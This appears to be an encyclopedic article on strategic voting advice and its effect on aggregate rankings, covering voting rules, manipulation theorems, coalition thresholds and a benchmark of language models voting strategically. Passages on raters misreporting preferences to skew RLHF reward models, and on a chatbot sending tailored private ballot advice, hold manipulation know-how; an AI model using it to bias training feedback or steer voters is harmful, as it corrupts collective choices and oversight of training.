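# Strategic advice to voters and human raters, and its effect on aggregate rankings

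## Who advises, who votes and who uses the ranking

Strategic advice is a recommendation to cast a particular ballot because of its effect on the result. The adviser tries to change the voter's ballot without changing the voter's preferences. For example, an adviser might tell a small party's supporter that the party cannot win the seat and that voting for a larger ally would keep out a common opponent. Similarly, a colleague might tell a paid rater of chatbot answers that a harsh score will shape the finished chatbot more than an honest one. Most of the tools for working out whether such advice can have any effect come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one collective choice.

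An adviser, either a person or software, recommends what to report. Voters (or raters, where the task is to judge products or answers) decide whether to follow the advice, then submit their ballots. An aggregation rule turns the ballots into an aggregate ranking, a collective order of the options. A decision maker then acts on that ranking. For example, an electoral commission seats the winner, a firm buys the chatbot at the top of a leaderboard, or a training process adjusts a model towards the highest-ranked answers. Because the adviser can influence only the ballots, a recommendation can overturn the ranking when a handful of voters follow it or leave it unchanged when thousands do, depending largely on the rule.

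### Four rules and 23 voters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes many aggregation rules. Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under approval voting, each voter names any number of options, and the option with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the options, and an option earns one point for every option below it on each ballot. Total points determine the final order. Instant-runoff voting also uses rankings. The counters remove the option with the fewest first places, transfer its ballots to their next choice, and repeat until one option has a majority.

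These rules can disagree badly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda, C gets 25 points, from six first places worth two points each and thirteen second places worth one. B has 24 and A has 20, so the order is C, B, A. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first because it has six first places, against eight for A and nine for B. Four of C's ballots pass to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11 and the order is reversed to A, B, C.

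Plurality gives a third winner, B, with nine votes. Under approval voting, B wins if everybody approves only a favourite, and C wins with 19 approvals if everybody approves two options. These differences arise even when all ballots are honest. The margins under the two ranking rules are only one Borda point and one vote in the final round, so a few voters who took advice could change the winner under either rule.

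A ranking contains a comparison of every pair of options. In the 23 ballots, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other one head to head. An option's Borda total is the sum of its votes in these comparisons, so C's total is 15 + 10 = 25. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* defines the Borda score this way, as a count of pairwise wins. Some systems collect only comparisons, showing each rater two options at a time. Their operators often fit a statistical model to the answers, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which option wins.

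Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train chatbots. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, raters see two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to those choices so that it can score outputs no rater has seen. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. Because raters disagree, the fitting step has to reconcile their preferences, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard approaches amount to an implicit Borda count. Like voters, raters can misreport their preferences to influence the result.

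Theorists build examples like the 23 voters to make rules disagree, and rules seem to disagree less often in real elections. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, survey work on about 3,000 ranked elections from the United States, Scotland and Australia. In over 99% of them, instant runoff chose the same winner as the rules that elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. This is reassuring about those two approaches in political elections. It is much less informative about Borda, which did considerably worse in the same research, or about contests among AI models, where the options and the electorate are very different from those in political elections.

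### Whose interest the advice serves

A sincere ballot states the voter's true preferences, while a strategic ballot departs from them to get a result the voter likes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a Borda election with five voters and four candidates. One voter truly ranks them A, C, B, D. If she votes that way, C wins with 10 points and A comes second with 9. If she writes A, B, D, C instead, C drops to 8 points and A, her favourite, wins with 9, so an adviser who recommended this ballot would have helped her.

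Now suppose the adviser secretly wants D. The adviser could truthfully warn her that C is about to win and recommend the ballot D, A, B, C to stop C. C would lose, but D, the candidate she likes least, would win with 9 points against 8 each for A and C. Both recommendations come with the same argument (bury C), and she can check which candidate each would elect only if she knows how the other four people voted.

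Most real advisers probably fall somewhere between these two. Russia's Anti-Corruption Foundation ran a campaign called Smart Voting against the ruling party in the 2021 legislative election. The foundation was pursuing its own goal, which many of the people it addressed shared. Parties in Australia hand out how-to-vote cards, which suggest an order for the whole ballot. A party and its supporters want much the same thing until the party has a tactical reason to rank a rival that its supporters dislike. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian parties whose own voters punished them for tactical cards. The paper treats this as a general drawback of advising, since a community leader who asks members to misreport their preferences may lose those who refuse.

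### Advice among the other ways to move a result

Persuasion changes what voters believe or want, and therefore how they vote. One way to distinguish it from strategic advice is to ask whether the voter's sincere ballot would change, since only persuasion changes it. The distinction is sometimes unclear. News about the polls, for instance, changes a voter's beliefs about other voters but not their opinion of the candidates.

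Bribing voters is similar to advising them. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) defines the basic bribery problem as deciding, given everybody's ballots, a favoured candidate and a number *k*, whether an outsider can make the candidate win by changing at most *k* ballots. An adviser with a favourite candidate would want to do the same calculation, since prices and budgets come in only in a later version. But voters go along with a briber and an adviser for different reasons. A briber can dictate any ballot, because the payment makes up for a worse result. An adviser who pays nothing has to convince followers that the result will be better for them, or rely on their trust.

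Faliszewski and colleagues distinguish bribery from control, in which the organisers interfere, for example by adding or deleting candidates. Control can work even if nobody casts a false ballot. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters all prefer B to D, but a moderator gets D elected by choosing the order of the majority votes: A against B, then A against C, then C against D.

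Fake accounts add ballots without changing the existing ones. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under several names. Conitzer and colleagues note that this property matters for internet votes but not for a faculty meeting that votes by a show of hands.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, offers a map on which all of these have a place. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is concerned with AI systems that would take their ethics from the combined values of society, and asks how somebody could bias the combination. "Manipulation" in this usage covers any action that shifts the collective result in the actor's favour, up to and including killing the people who disagree. (Social choice theorists usually mean only strategic voting by the word.) Baum sorts the possibilities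 by what they affect and by whether they change the system's design or its use:

| What it affects | Design | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing: who counts | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement: how the system learns each person's values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| Aggregation: how it combines them | Gerrymander | No entry |

The bottom right cell is empty because Baum treats any tampering with the count as a change of design. The moderator's choice of a convenient voting order belongs in the cell to its left. Fake accounts belong under standing, along with Baum's concern that someone might mass-produce AI systems that have a say.

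Persuasion and strategic voting belong to the same cell, measurement during implementation, and bribery fits there too. Baum describes two kinds of act in that cell: changing other people's values and misreporting one's own. Strategic advice combines features of both, because an outsider gets people to change what they report without changing their values. It is hard to detect from the ballots alone, since every ballot comes from a real, eligible person who chose to cast it.

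Baum thinks some things on the map, such as ethics teaching and open debate, should be encouraged. Strategic advice also needs to be judged case by case, as the voter who could end up with either A or D would agree.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem settles

Strategic advice would be pointless under a strategyproof rule, meaning one under which no participant can ever gain by misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on such rules. Their result covers any deterministic rule, meaning one that makes no use of chance, that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings. If at least three options can win and there is no dictator, a voter who is guaranteed his or her favourite among the possible winners, then the rule is not strategyproof. For some set of true preferences, some voter gets a better result by submitting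 a false ranking. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) contains the first published proof, and *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states the result precisely.

Each of the theorem's conditions matters. Majority voting is strategyproof when only two options can win. If the rule can use chance, it is also strategyproof to draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice, or to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Chance allows little more than this, because Gibbard showed that every strategyproof rule that uses it is a lottery over rules in which either one voter decides everything or only two options can win. The theorem covers a rule only together with its method of breaking ties. It applies to rules that choose a single winner, but Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, proved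 a counterpart for rules that output a whole ranking.

A voting rule fails the theorem's test if one voter can gain by voting insincerely under one set of preferences, even if no real electorate ever comes near those preferences. The theorem therefore doesn't show that all voting is hopelessly open to gaming, though people sometimes read it that way. It doesn't establish how often such chances arise, who could find them, or how much voters could gain from them.

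The best evidence on frequency comes from the same 3,000 or so elections. Flanigan and Volić report that two strategic moves, burying a strong rival at the bottom of the ballot and leaving the lower ranks blank, are not a problem under instant runoff and are a slight weakness of the Condorcet methods. The instant-runoff result is unsurprising, because counters don't read a ballot's lower ranks until its higher choices are out of the race, so neither move could have helped. Under that rule, voters can gain by changing the top of the ballot, for instance by deserting a favourite who would lose the final round. Flanigan and Volić also acknowledge the criticism that these ballots may not be a fair test of other rules, since people might have voted differently under them.

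A voter needs information and computation to find a ballot that gets a better result than an honest one. The idealized version of the problem assumes a lot of information. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, a 2026 benchmark, gives the model playing the voter its own true ranking, the rule, the tie-breaking order and every other ballot. Hardly any human voter knows all that. Even with full information, the search can be difficult. Since 1989, computer scientists have studied which voting rules make it NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case quickly. An adviser with polls and a computer has more information and computing power than the voters it advises, which is a good part of why they would want advice.

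Berker and colleagues measure how much a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. They count the extra copies of the voter's truthful ballot needed, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good for that voter as the best false ballot. With *m* candidates and *n* voters, the number is *m* − 2 for Borda, (*n* − 1)/2 rounded up for plurality, and *n* − 1 for instant runoff.

Their example for instant runoff has 1,001 voters and four candidates. D has 500 first places, B and C have 250 each, and the last voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, D. If she votes honestly, A is eliminated and her ballot passes to B. C is then last by one vote, C's ballots pass to D, and D, her least favourite, wins. If she puts C first instead, B is eliminated, B's ballots pass to C, and C beats D by 501 to 500. To be sure of doing as well honestly, she would need 1,000 extra copies of her ballot, enough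 to form a majority by herself, whereas under Borda two extra copies would be enough.

Instant runoff looks robust in the election data but does very badly on this measure, because the measure considers only the worst case and the data mostly contain ordinary ones. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every candidate win in some election can guarantee a figure below *m* − 2 for electorates of every size, so no such rule can do much better than Borda on this measure.

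All of these results concern one voter who changes one ballot while everyone else's ballots stay the same. Advice usually reaches many people at once, and *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* (2013) points out that when several like-minded voters all make a change that would have helped any one of them alone, the outcome may not help them.

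## How many people must follow the advice

An adviser who addresses a crowd can choose which ballot to recommend but not how many people cast it. The 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues is small enough to work out the result for each possible number of followers. Suppose the advice goes to the largest group, the nine voters who rank B first, C second and A last (BCA).

### Nine voters under two rules

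Under the Borda count, honest ballots elect C, one point ahead of B. The nine would rather have B. They already give B the maximum of two points each, so all they can do is hurt C, and the adviser tells them to report BAC. Each voter who follows takes one point from C and hands it to A:

| Followers | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 24 | B and C tie |
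| 2 | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 22 | B |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 21 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 20 | A |
| 9 | 29 | 24 | 16 | A |

The advice works if two or three voters follow it, but if five or more do, A wins, even though all nine voters like A least. Every further follower adds to A's lead. A voter who hears the advice doesn't know whether she will be the third follower or the fifth, so the advice can backfire even though nobody is misinformed about the other voters' preferences or makes an arithmetic mistake.

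Under instant runoff, honest voting eliminates C first and elects A. The adviser tells the same nine voters to report CBA, which moves their second choice to the top. If one voter follows the advice, A and B have eight first places each and C has seven, so C is still eliminated and A still wins by 12 to 11. If two follow it, B has seven first places and A and C have eight each, so B is eliminated. B's seven ballots transfer to C, who beats A by 15 to 8. Further followers don't change this result, because C receives their votes directly rather than by transfer. Two or more followers therefore replace A with C, whom all nine prefer, and no number of followers makes the outcome worse for them.

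The nine had less to lose under instant runoff, where they were about to get their last choice and couldn't do worse, than under Borda, where they were about to get their second choice. That mostly explains the difference in results, so it would be wrong to conclude that instant runoff is the safer rule.

### Overshooting, undershooting and safe votes

Arkadii Slinko and Shaun White, of the University of Auckland, had the idea of overshooting while watching how people voted in New Zealand's 2005 general election. In *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* they consider a group of voters with identical preferences and one false ballot that any of them might cast. A member has an incentive to cast it if she and some of the others would get a better result by casting it together, even if she could not change the result alone.

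The group can overshoot if some number of followers would improve on the honest result but a larger number would make it worse than honesty, as with the five BCA voters who elect A. It can undershoot if a large enough number would improve the result but a smaller number would make it worse. A strategic vote is safe if neither can happen, so that its users never end up with a worse result than honest voting would have given them, however many of their group join in. (These definitions fit rules that treat all voters alike. For other rules it also matters which voters follow.)

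Undershooting, where too few followers make the result worse for themselves, is the more surprising problem, because too few followers usually change nothing, as with the lone follower under instant runoff. Ties aside, it cannot occur with three candidates under Borda or any other rule that awards points by rank. *Non-dictatorial Social Choice Rules Are Safely Manipulable* (Slinko and White, 2008) gives a Borda example with five candidates and 41 voters. Honest ballots give B 110 points, C 109 and A 102, with D and E far behind. Ten voters rank the candidates D, A, B, E, C and are advised to vote A, D, E, B, C instead. Each one who does so adds a point to A and takes one from B. If two to six follow the advice, B falls below C but A does not pass C, so C, their last choice, wins. If eight or more follow it, A, their second choice, wins. The ten voters should therefore ignore the advice unless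 at least eight of them will follow it.

Voters can overshoot in runoffs as well. In another of Slinko and White's examples, 23 voters use a two-round runoff: four rank the candidates ABC, six ACB, seven BAC and six CBA. If everyone votes honestly, A and B reach the second round and B wins by 13 to 10. The ABC voters could help A by sending C, a weaker opponent, into the second round in B's place. If two of them vote for C in the first round, A faces C in the second and wins by 17 to 6. If all four do it, A is eliminated in the first round and C, their last choice, beats B by 12 to 11.

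Borda sometimes allows safe advice. In an example with 94 voters, B has 99 points, A has 96 and C has 87. If the 17 ABC voters are advised to bury B by writing ACB, A wins when four to eight of them follow the advice, but C, their last choice, wins when ten or more do, so the advice is unsafe. The 15 ACB voters can safely write CAB. C wins if at least 13 of them do so, and otherwise B, their last choice, remains the winner.

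Slinko and White call a strategic vote an escape when the honest winner is the group's last choice. Escapes are always safe, and they are the easiest kind of advice to defend in public. One of their examples is the 2000 US presidential election, in which a voter who preferred Ralph Nader to Al Gore and Gore to George W. Bush could escape Bush by voting for Gore. In Florida, the decisive state, Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Gore, while 97,488 people voted for Nader. Gore would have won if about one in 180 Nader voters had switched to him, and any number could have switched without risk.

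### Why some safe advice always exists

Slinko and White's main theorem applies to the same voting rules as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: those that have at least three alternatives, have no dictator, and are onto, meaning that every alternative wins for some set of ballots. Under any such rule, a voter has an incentive to cast a safe strategic vote for at least one set of preferences across the electorate. They also prove that, for some set of preferences, a voter acting alone can improve the result with a ballot that stays safe if others who share her preferences copy it.

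The proof starts from the false ballot that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees exists. If that ballot is safe, the proof is complete. Otherwise, Slinko and White use the harm it can do to find a safe vote in a different election.

In the case of undershooting, suppose the whole group would do well by switching, but some smaller sets of followers would do badly. Take the largest set that gets a worse result than the whole group would, and imagine an election in which the people in that set sincerely hold the recommended ranking, while the rest of the group keep their old preferences. The result of sincere voting is now the bad one. If any of the rest switch, the set of people casting the recommended ballot becomes larger than the largest bad set, so the result has to improve and the switch is safe for them.

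Overshooting is harder to handle in the proof. Suppose there are three candidates, and B wins if the ABC voters are all honest, A wins if some of them follow the advice, and C wins if all of them do. If the recommended ballot was CBA, consider an election in which the number of followers that makes A win really do prefer C to B to A. Their last choice, A, wins, but they can make B win by reporting ABC, so they have an escape. Similar reversals deal with BCA and BAC. For the two remaining false ballots, ACB and CAB, the proof merges the electorate into two blocs that each vote as one person, and goes through their possible ballots until it finds a safe vote. It then extends the result to more candidates, one at a time, by considering ballots that all put the same candidate last, so that the rule in effect chooses among the others.

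Like the theorem it builds on, this one does not establish frequency. Slinko and White give an example of an election in which the only strategic vote is unsafe. Eighty voters award three points to their first choice and one to their second, and B wins if they all vote sincerely. Thirty of them rank the candidates ABC. If 11 to 19 of those thirty vote ACB instead, A wins, but if more than 20 do, C wins.

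Safety also depends on the assumptions that one group with identical preferences gets one recommended ballot and that everybody else votes honestly. If a second group gets advice too, both groups' advice can fail, as in the following plurality election with four voters. Ties go to A before B and to B before C. One voter ranks the candidates ABC, another ranks them BAC, and the other two put C first, so C wins if everyone votes honestly. The first voter could elect B by voting for B, and the second could elect A by voting for A. If both do this, A and B get one vote each and C still wins with two.

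Two recommendations that are each safe alone can hurt a group if its members split between them. Slinko and White describe a hypothetical pair of like-minded voters who have two safe false ballots available. If both cast the same one, their favourite wins, but if they cast different ones, their last choice wins. Competing tactical-voting sites could split their users this way even if each site's advice were safe on its own.

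### The square-root threshold

Two followers can decide an election among 23 people. Working out how many it takes among a million requires a model of how everyone else votes. The usual starting point is impartial culture, a model in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Candidates then differ in support only by chance.

*Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* (Pritchard and Wilson, 2009) shows that under this model the candidates' scores grow in proportion to the number of voters, *n*, but the gaps between them grow only like √*n*. Similarly, 10,000 coin tosses rarely produce a gap of more than about 200 between heads and tails.

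For Borda with three candidates the size of the gap is easy to work out. Take any two of the candidates. A random ballot changes the gap between them by one point (four of the six rankings) or two points (the other two rankings), and is as likely to favour one as the other. The average squared change is (4 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 6 = 2, so after *n* ballots the standard deviation of the gap is √(2*n*). Since a follower who buries the leader closes the gap to the runner-up by one point, the gap is also roughly the number of followers needed. The table compares this with a contest in which one candidate is really more popular, by an average of 0.05 points per voter:

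| Voters | Typical gap from chance alone | Share of voters | Gap from a real lead of 0.05 points per voter | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 14% | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 141 | 1.4% | 500 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 0.14% | 50,000 | 5% |

When only chance separates the candidates, a hundred times as many voters means that only ten times as many people must follow the advice. If one candidate has a real lead, even a small one, that lead grows in proportion to the number of voters and soon becomes much larger than the differences due to chance.

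Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, proved a general version for rules that award points by rank. They fix the number of candidates and let the number of voters, *n*, grow. If the coalition grows more slowly than √*n*, the chance that it can change the winner falls to zero. This part of the result assumes that voters decide independently and not too predictably, though their tendencies can be quite different.

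The result for larger coalitions assumes that all the other voters draw their rankings from the same distribution. It covers coalitions that grow faster than √*n* but still become a vanishing share of the electorate. When two or more candidates share the highest expected score, such a coalition can almost always decide which of them wins, but it can almost never stop a candidate who alone has the highest expected score. Exact ties in expected score must be rare in practice, so the square-root threshold is best read as applying to very close contests.

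Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extended the threshold from points rules to a much wider class, which includes instant runoff and every other commonly studied rule that they knew of. They also showed that if a coalition among *n* voters grows like *n* to some power *p* below one half, its chance of success shrinks at least as fast as *n* to the power *p* − ½. For example, a coalition that grew like the fourth root of the electorate would go from 10 members among 10,000 voters to about 32 among a million, and the bound on its chance of success would fall by about two thirds.

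These results leave open what happens when the coalition is about the size of √*n*. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that for coalitions of size *c*√*n*, the probability of success rises smoothly from zero to one as *c* increases, with no tipping point. The proof assumes that every candidate keeps some minimum chance of winning however large the electorate gets, which rules out contests with a clear favourite. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (Walsh, 2010) had already found the same gradual rise in simulations where all members of a coalition cast the same ballot, as the audience of a single public recommendation would.

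*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) gives the sharpest estimate. For many common rules with *n* voters, the chance that some group of at most *B* voters could get a winner they all prefer by misreporting is of order *B*/√*n*, until *B* reaches about √*n*. In an electorate of a million, each extra follower adds about a tenth of a percentage point, so with a hundred followers the chance is very roughly 10%. Electing the candidate who would otherwise come last is much harder. Under most points rules with *m* candidates, the chance is of order (*B*/√*n*) to the power *m* − 1, or about 1% with a hundred followers and three candidates. These figures leave out constant factors that depend on the rule. They also give only the chance that a suitable group exists somewhere in the electorate, and an adviser would still have to find its members and convince them.

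It is uncertain how far these results apply to real electorates. Xia acknowledges the criticism that impartial culture is unrealistic, as do Pritchard and Wilson, who chose it anyway because it produces close results, which are the ones worth manipulating. Xia's estimate holds for many other distributions too, but it still needs voters to act independently. If even a small fixed share of ballots can depart from the model in the worst possible way, the chance of influence no longer shrinks as the electorate grows. Correlation between voters can also make the adviser's task harder. *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* cites earlier work by Slinko on a model in which voters are not independent, where the smallest successful coalition can on average be a fixed share of the electorate. Voters who share news, parties and neighbours are not independent, so for most political elections the number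 who must follow the advice is probably better estimated as a percentage of the electorate than as its square root.

In close contests, the number of followers at which the advice backfires also grows with the square root of the number of voters. Suppose 10,000 voters choose among three candidates by Borda, and C is 50 points ahead of B, who is 150 points ahead of A. Gaps of this size are ordinary under impartial culture, where each of the six possible rankings has about 1,667 supporters. If an adviser tells the BCA voters to write BAC, B wins when 51 to 149 of them do so, but A, their last choice, wins when 151 or more do. The advice helps if between 3% and 9% of the group follow it and backfires above that, so an adviser with a large and loyal audience would do better not to give it.

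### Different ballots for different followers

Overshooting happens because all the followers push in the same direction. In the Borda example with 23 voters, each follower gives A another point, even after A has enough. An adviser who could speak to each voter privately would ask three of the nine to report BAC and the other six to vote honestly. If they all did as asked, B would win with 24 points, against 23 for A and 22 for C.

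The other 14 voters give A 20 points, C 16 and B 6. The nine followers add 18 points to B's total, bringing it to 24, and divide their nine second places, worth a point each, between A and C. B stays ahead only if A gets at most three of these points and C at most seven, so the adviser has to tell two or three followers to rank A second and the rest to rank C second. Tailored ballots cannot always prevent overshooting. If B had one point fewer, no division would work, because A and C have 45 points between them and one of the two would have at least 23.

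Procaccia and Rosenschein use the same idea in their proof. Their manipulators all rank the favourite first and take turns putting different rivals last, so that no rival gains as much as the favourite. Rotating the rivals also makes each follower more useful. If new voters join a Borda election with five candidates and all cast the same ballot, each gives the favourite four points and the rival they rank second three, so the favourite gains only one point per follower over that rival. If they rotate the four rivals through the lower places, each rival gets 1.5 points per follower on average and the favourite gains 2.5 on all of them, so adding followers can only help.

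An adviser doesn't need to know the other ballots to benefit from this. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2012) looks for the best plan for a coalition that knows only how likely various ballots are. Under impartial culture, when each voter approves a fixed number of candidates, the best plan is for every member to approve the coalition's candidate and for the coalition to spread its remaining approvals as evenly as possible over the rivals. For Borda with three candidates and an even number of members, the best plan is a split between the two rivals that is even or very nearly even.

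Such a coalition is hard to organise. Slinko and White point out that somebody has to bring the members together, work out who should submit which ranking and tell each member privately, and that there is no obvious way to make them obey. They doubted that this would happen often, so they modelled a public figure who sends one message to everybody. A public figure can still split supporters crudely, for instance by asking only those born between January and April to rank A second. In a large group, about a third would rank A second if everybody followed the advice.

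A website or chatbot that answers each person separately can easily send private messages, and its operator can count how many people have received each recommendation. The operator still can't see who follows the advice, but can make sure that ignoring it does little harm. If three of the nine BCA voters are advised to report BAC and two of them ignore the advice, B and C tie. As long as the other six vote honestly, A can't win, however many of the three follow the advice.

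## Finding a ballot worth recommending

An adviser who can message each follower privately still has to work out which ballot to recommend. To do this, the adviser needs to know the voting rule, including how it breaks ties, and have some estimate of how everyone else will vote. The adviser then searches the ballots a follower could cast for the one that leads to the result that follower likes best.

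A laboratory election from *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?* (Dellis and Kröger, 2024) is small enough to search by hand. Three of its four voters cast the ballots BCA, CAB and CBA. The fourth prefers A to B and B to C, and receives $40 if A wins, $30 if B wins and $20 if C wins. Ties are settled at random. She has six possible ballots, with these expected payments:

| Her ballot | Instant runoff | Borda |
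|---|---|---|
| ABC (honest) | $22.50 | $20 |
| ACB | $20 | $20 |
| BAC | $25 | $25 |
| BCA | $25 | $20 |
| CAB | $20 | $20 |
| CBA | $20 | $20 |

Voting honestly hurts the voter under both rules. The best result she can get is a tie between B and C. Under instant runoff, either ballot that ranks B first produces that tie. Under Borda, she must also rank C last, because the point for second place would be enough for C to win.

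Under Borda, an adviser with one follower can skip most of this search. To test whether a particular candidate can be elected, she puts that candidate first and lists the others by the points they already have, fewest first, so that the strongest rival comes last. If that ballot doesn't elect the candidate, no other ballot will. Here the other three voters give A one point, B three and C five, so the ballot to test for B is BAC.

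Nobody knows a similar shortcut for instant runoff. Moving a candidate up a ballot can make that candidate lose, because it can change which rival is eliminated first and where that rival's votes go. The adviser therefore has to consider the possible orders of elimination, and their number grows very quickly with the number of candidates.

### What the hardness results protect

John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether even one voter can elect a given candidate by misreporting under the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant runoff. In *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, De Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026) count computational hardness among the rule's attractions, along with the rarity of chances to manipulate it and the mental effort of spotting them.

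Two research teams independently proved in 2011 that finding effective false ballots under Borda becomes computationally hard once two voters coordinate. With one false ballot, the adviser uses each score once and should give the largest remaining score to the weakest remaining rival. With two ballots, each rival gets two scores, and their sum must keep that rival below the favourite. No known fast method solves this problem in every case.

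An adviser who sends everyone the same ballot avoids the puzzle, because a hundred identical ballots work like one ballot with a hundred times the weight, and the shortcut applies again. Even with different ballots, the hardness may matter little in practice. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2025) cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who concluded from work with approximate methods that Borda is usually fairly easy to manipulate.

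These theorems describe the worst case as the number of candidates grows without limit, and they offer almost no protection when there are few candidates. There are 120 ways to rank five candidates and about 3.6 million ways to rank ten, so a computer that counted a thousand elections a second could try every ranking of ten in about an hour. Trying every ranking of 15 would take it 41 years, but real ballots often hold fewer than 15 rankings. New York City lets voters rank at most five candidates, which leaves about 400,000 possible ballots in a race with 15 candidates, and the same computer could try them all in under seven minutes.

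*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) found that real elections can often be reduced further, to fewer candidates. It covers 110 ranked elections in New York City, Alaska and Portland, some with as many as 30 candidates, and calculates the smallest number of extra ballots that would make a losing candidate win. That problem is also intractable in general, but the method first discards candidates who could not affect the result even with a set number of extra ballots. It then tries every order of elimination among the rest, which is feasible for up to ten candidates.

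In one New York council primary with nine candidates, the runner-up, Jenny Low, needed extra ballots equal to about 17% of the total to win, and all of them could simply rank her first. In all 110 elections, ranking the candidate first required no more extra ballots than elaborate plans such as supporting a weak rival to get a strong one eliminated, as long as the extra ballots stayed below 20% of the total.

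This is good evidence that the computation is manageable, but weaker evidence about strategic advice. The extra ballots come from new voters, whereas an adviser's followers already have ballots and can only change how they fill them in. The calculation also uses complete ballot records, which become available only after the election. *Simpler Than You Think* mentions an earlier study, based on polls for the 2024 Republican primaries, in which backing a rival or a spoiler was a dominant strategy.

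### Exact search as a yardstick

A program that tries every possible ballot for one voter finds the best result any adviser could achieve for that voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, published in June 2026, uses this kind of search as an answer key. Its benchmark contains 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which orders candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. In half of the elections, a voter can gain by casting a false ballot. The benchmark's designers fixed that proportion, so it can't be used to estimate how often such chances come up.

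When a different ballot can improve the result for a voter, the best one improves it by an average of 1.26 places in the voter's true ranking. This average varies little between voting rules, from 1.10 for approval to 1.25 for Copeland and 1.32 for plurality, Borda and instant runoff. The rules differ much more in how many ballots work. A ballot picked at random improves the result 30% of the time under instant runoff, 27% under plurality and only 13% under Borda.

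The four-voter election above has the same pattern, with two improving ballots out of six under instant runoff and one under Borda. Under instant runoff, the lower ranks of a ballot often go unused, so several ballots can have the same effect. Useful false ballots are therefore not especially scarce under instant runoff when a voter can gain from one, but it is difficult to tell which ones they are.

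The benchmark is meant to test whether language models can tell when a dishonest ballot would improve the result. It gives each model every election under four prompts: one asks for an honest vote, one for the best obtainable result, one reminds the model that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert in voting theory. The scoring distinguishes a model that finds a ballot that improves the result from one that tries and fails, and from one that votes dishonestly when nothing could improve the result. Four models would produce 9,600 answers.

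The paper has no model scores yet, only baselines. In elections where a profitable ballot exists, an honest voter finds one 0% of the time, a random voter 22% and the exact search 100%. The missing scores may not matter much for advice in small elections, because a chatbot that can write and run a short program can do the exact search itself. The benchmark therefore mostly tests what a model can work out from a description in words.

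### Neural networks with partial information

Exact search assumes that the voter knows every other ballot. To test how well a manipulator could do with less information, Holliday and colleagues trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. If only large networks could gain by voting strategically under a given rule, that suggested the rule was hard to manipulate.

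Each network controlled one voter and received numbers for how much that voter valued each candidate. It also received one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- each candidate's number of first places
- the order of the candidates by first places, without the numbers
- the winner of every head-to-head contest
- the margin in every head-to-head contest
- the order of those margins by size
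- the winner or winners if everybody voted honestly

The network then chose one of the possible rankings (720 with six candidates). Holliday and colleagues measured its average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates. The gain could be negative, because a poorly chosen ranking can leave the voter worse off than an honest one. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator with full information and unlimited computing power.

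They tested plurality, instant runoff, Borda and five rules that elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Borda did badly, since networks could exploit it when they knew only who won each head-to-head contest. Instant runoff resisted networks with limited information quite well, although the ideal manipulator gained more under it than under some other rules. Two of the Condorcet rules, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the most resistant overall. When the simulated voters and candidates had positions on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating either rule.

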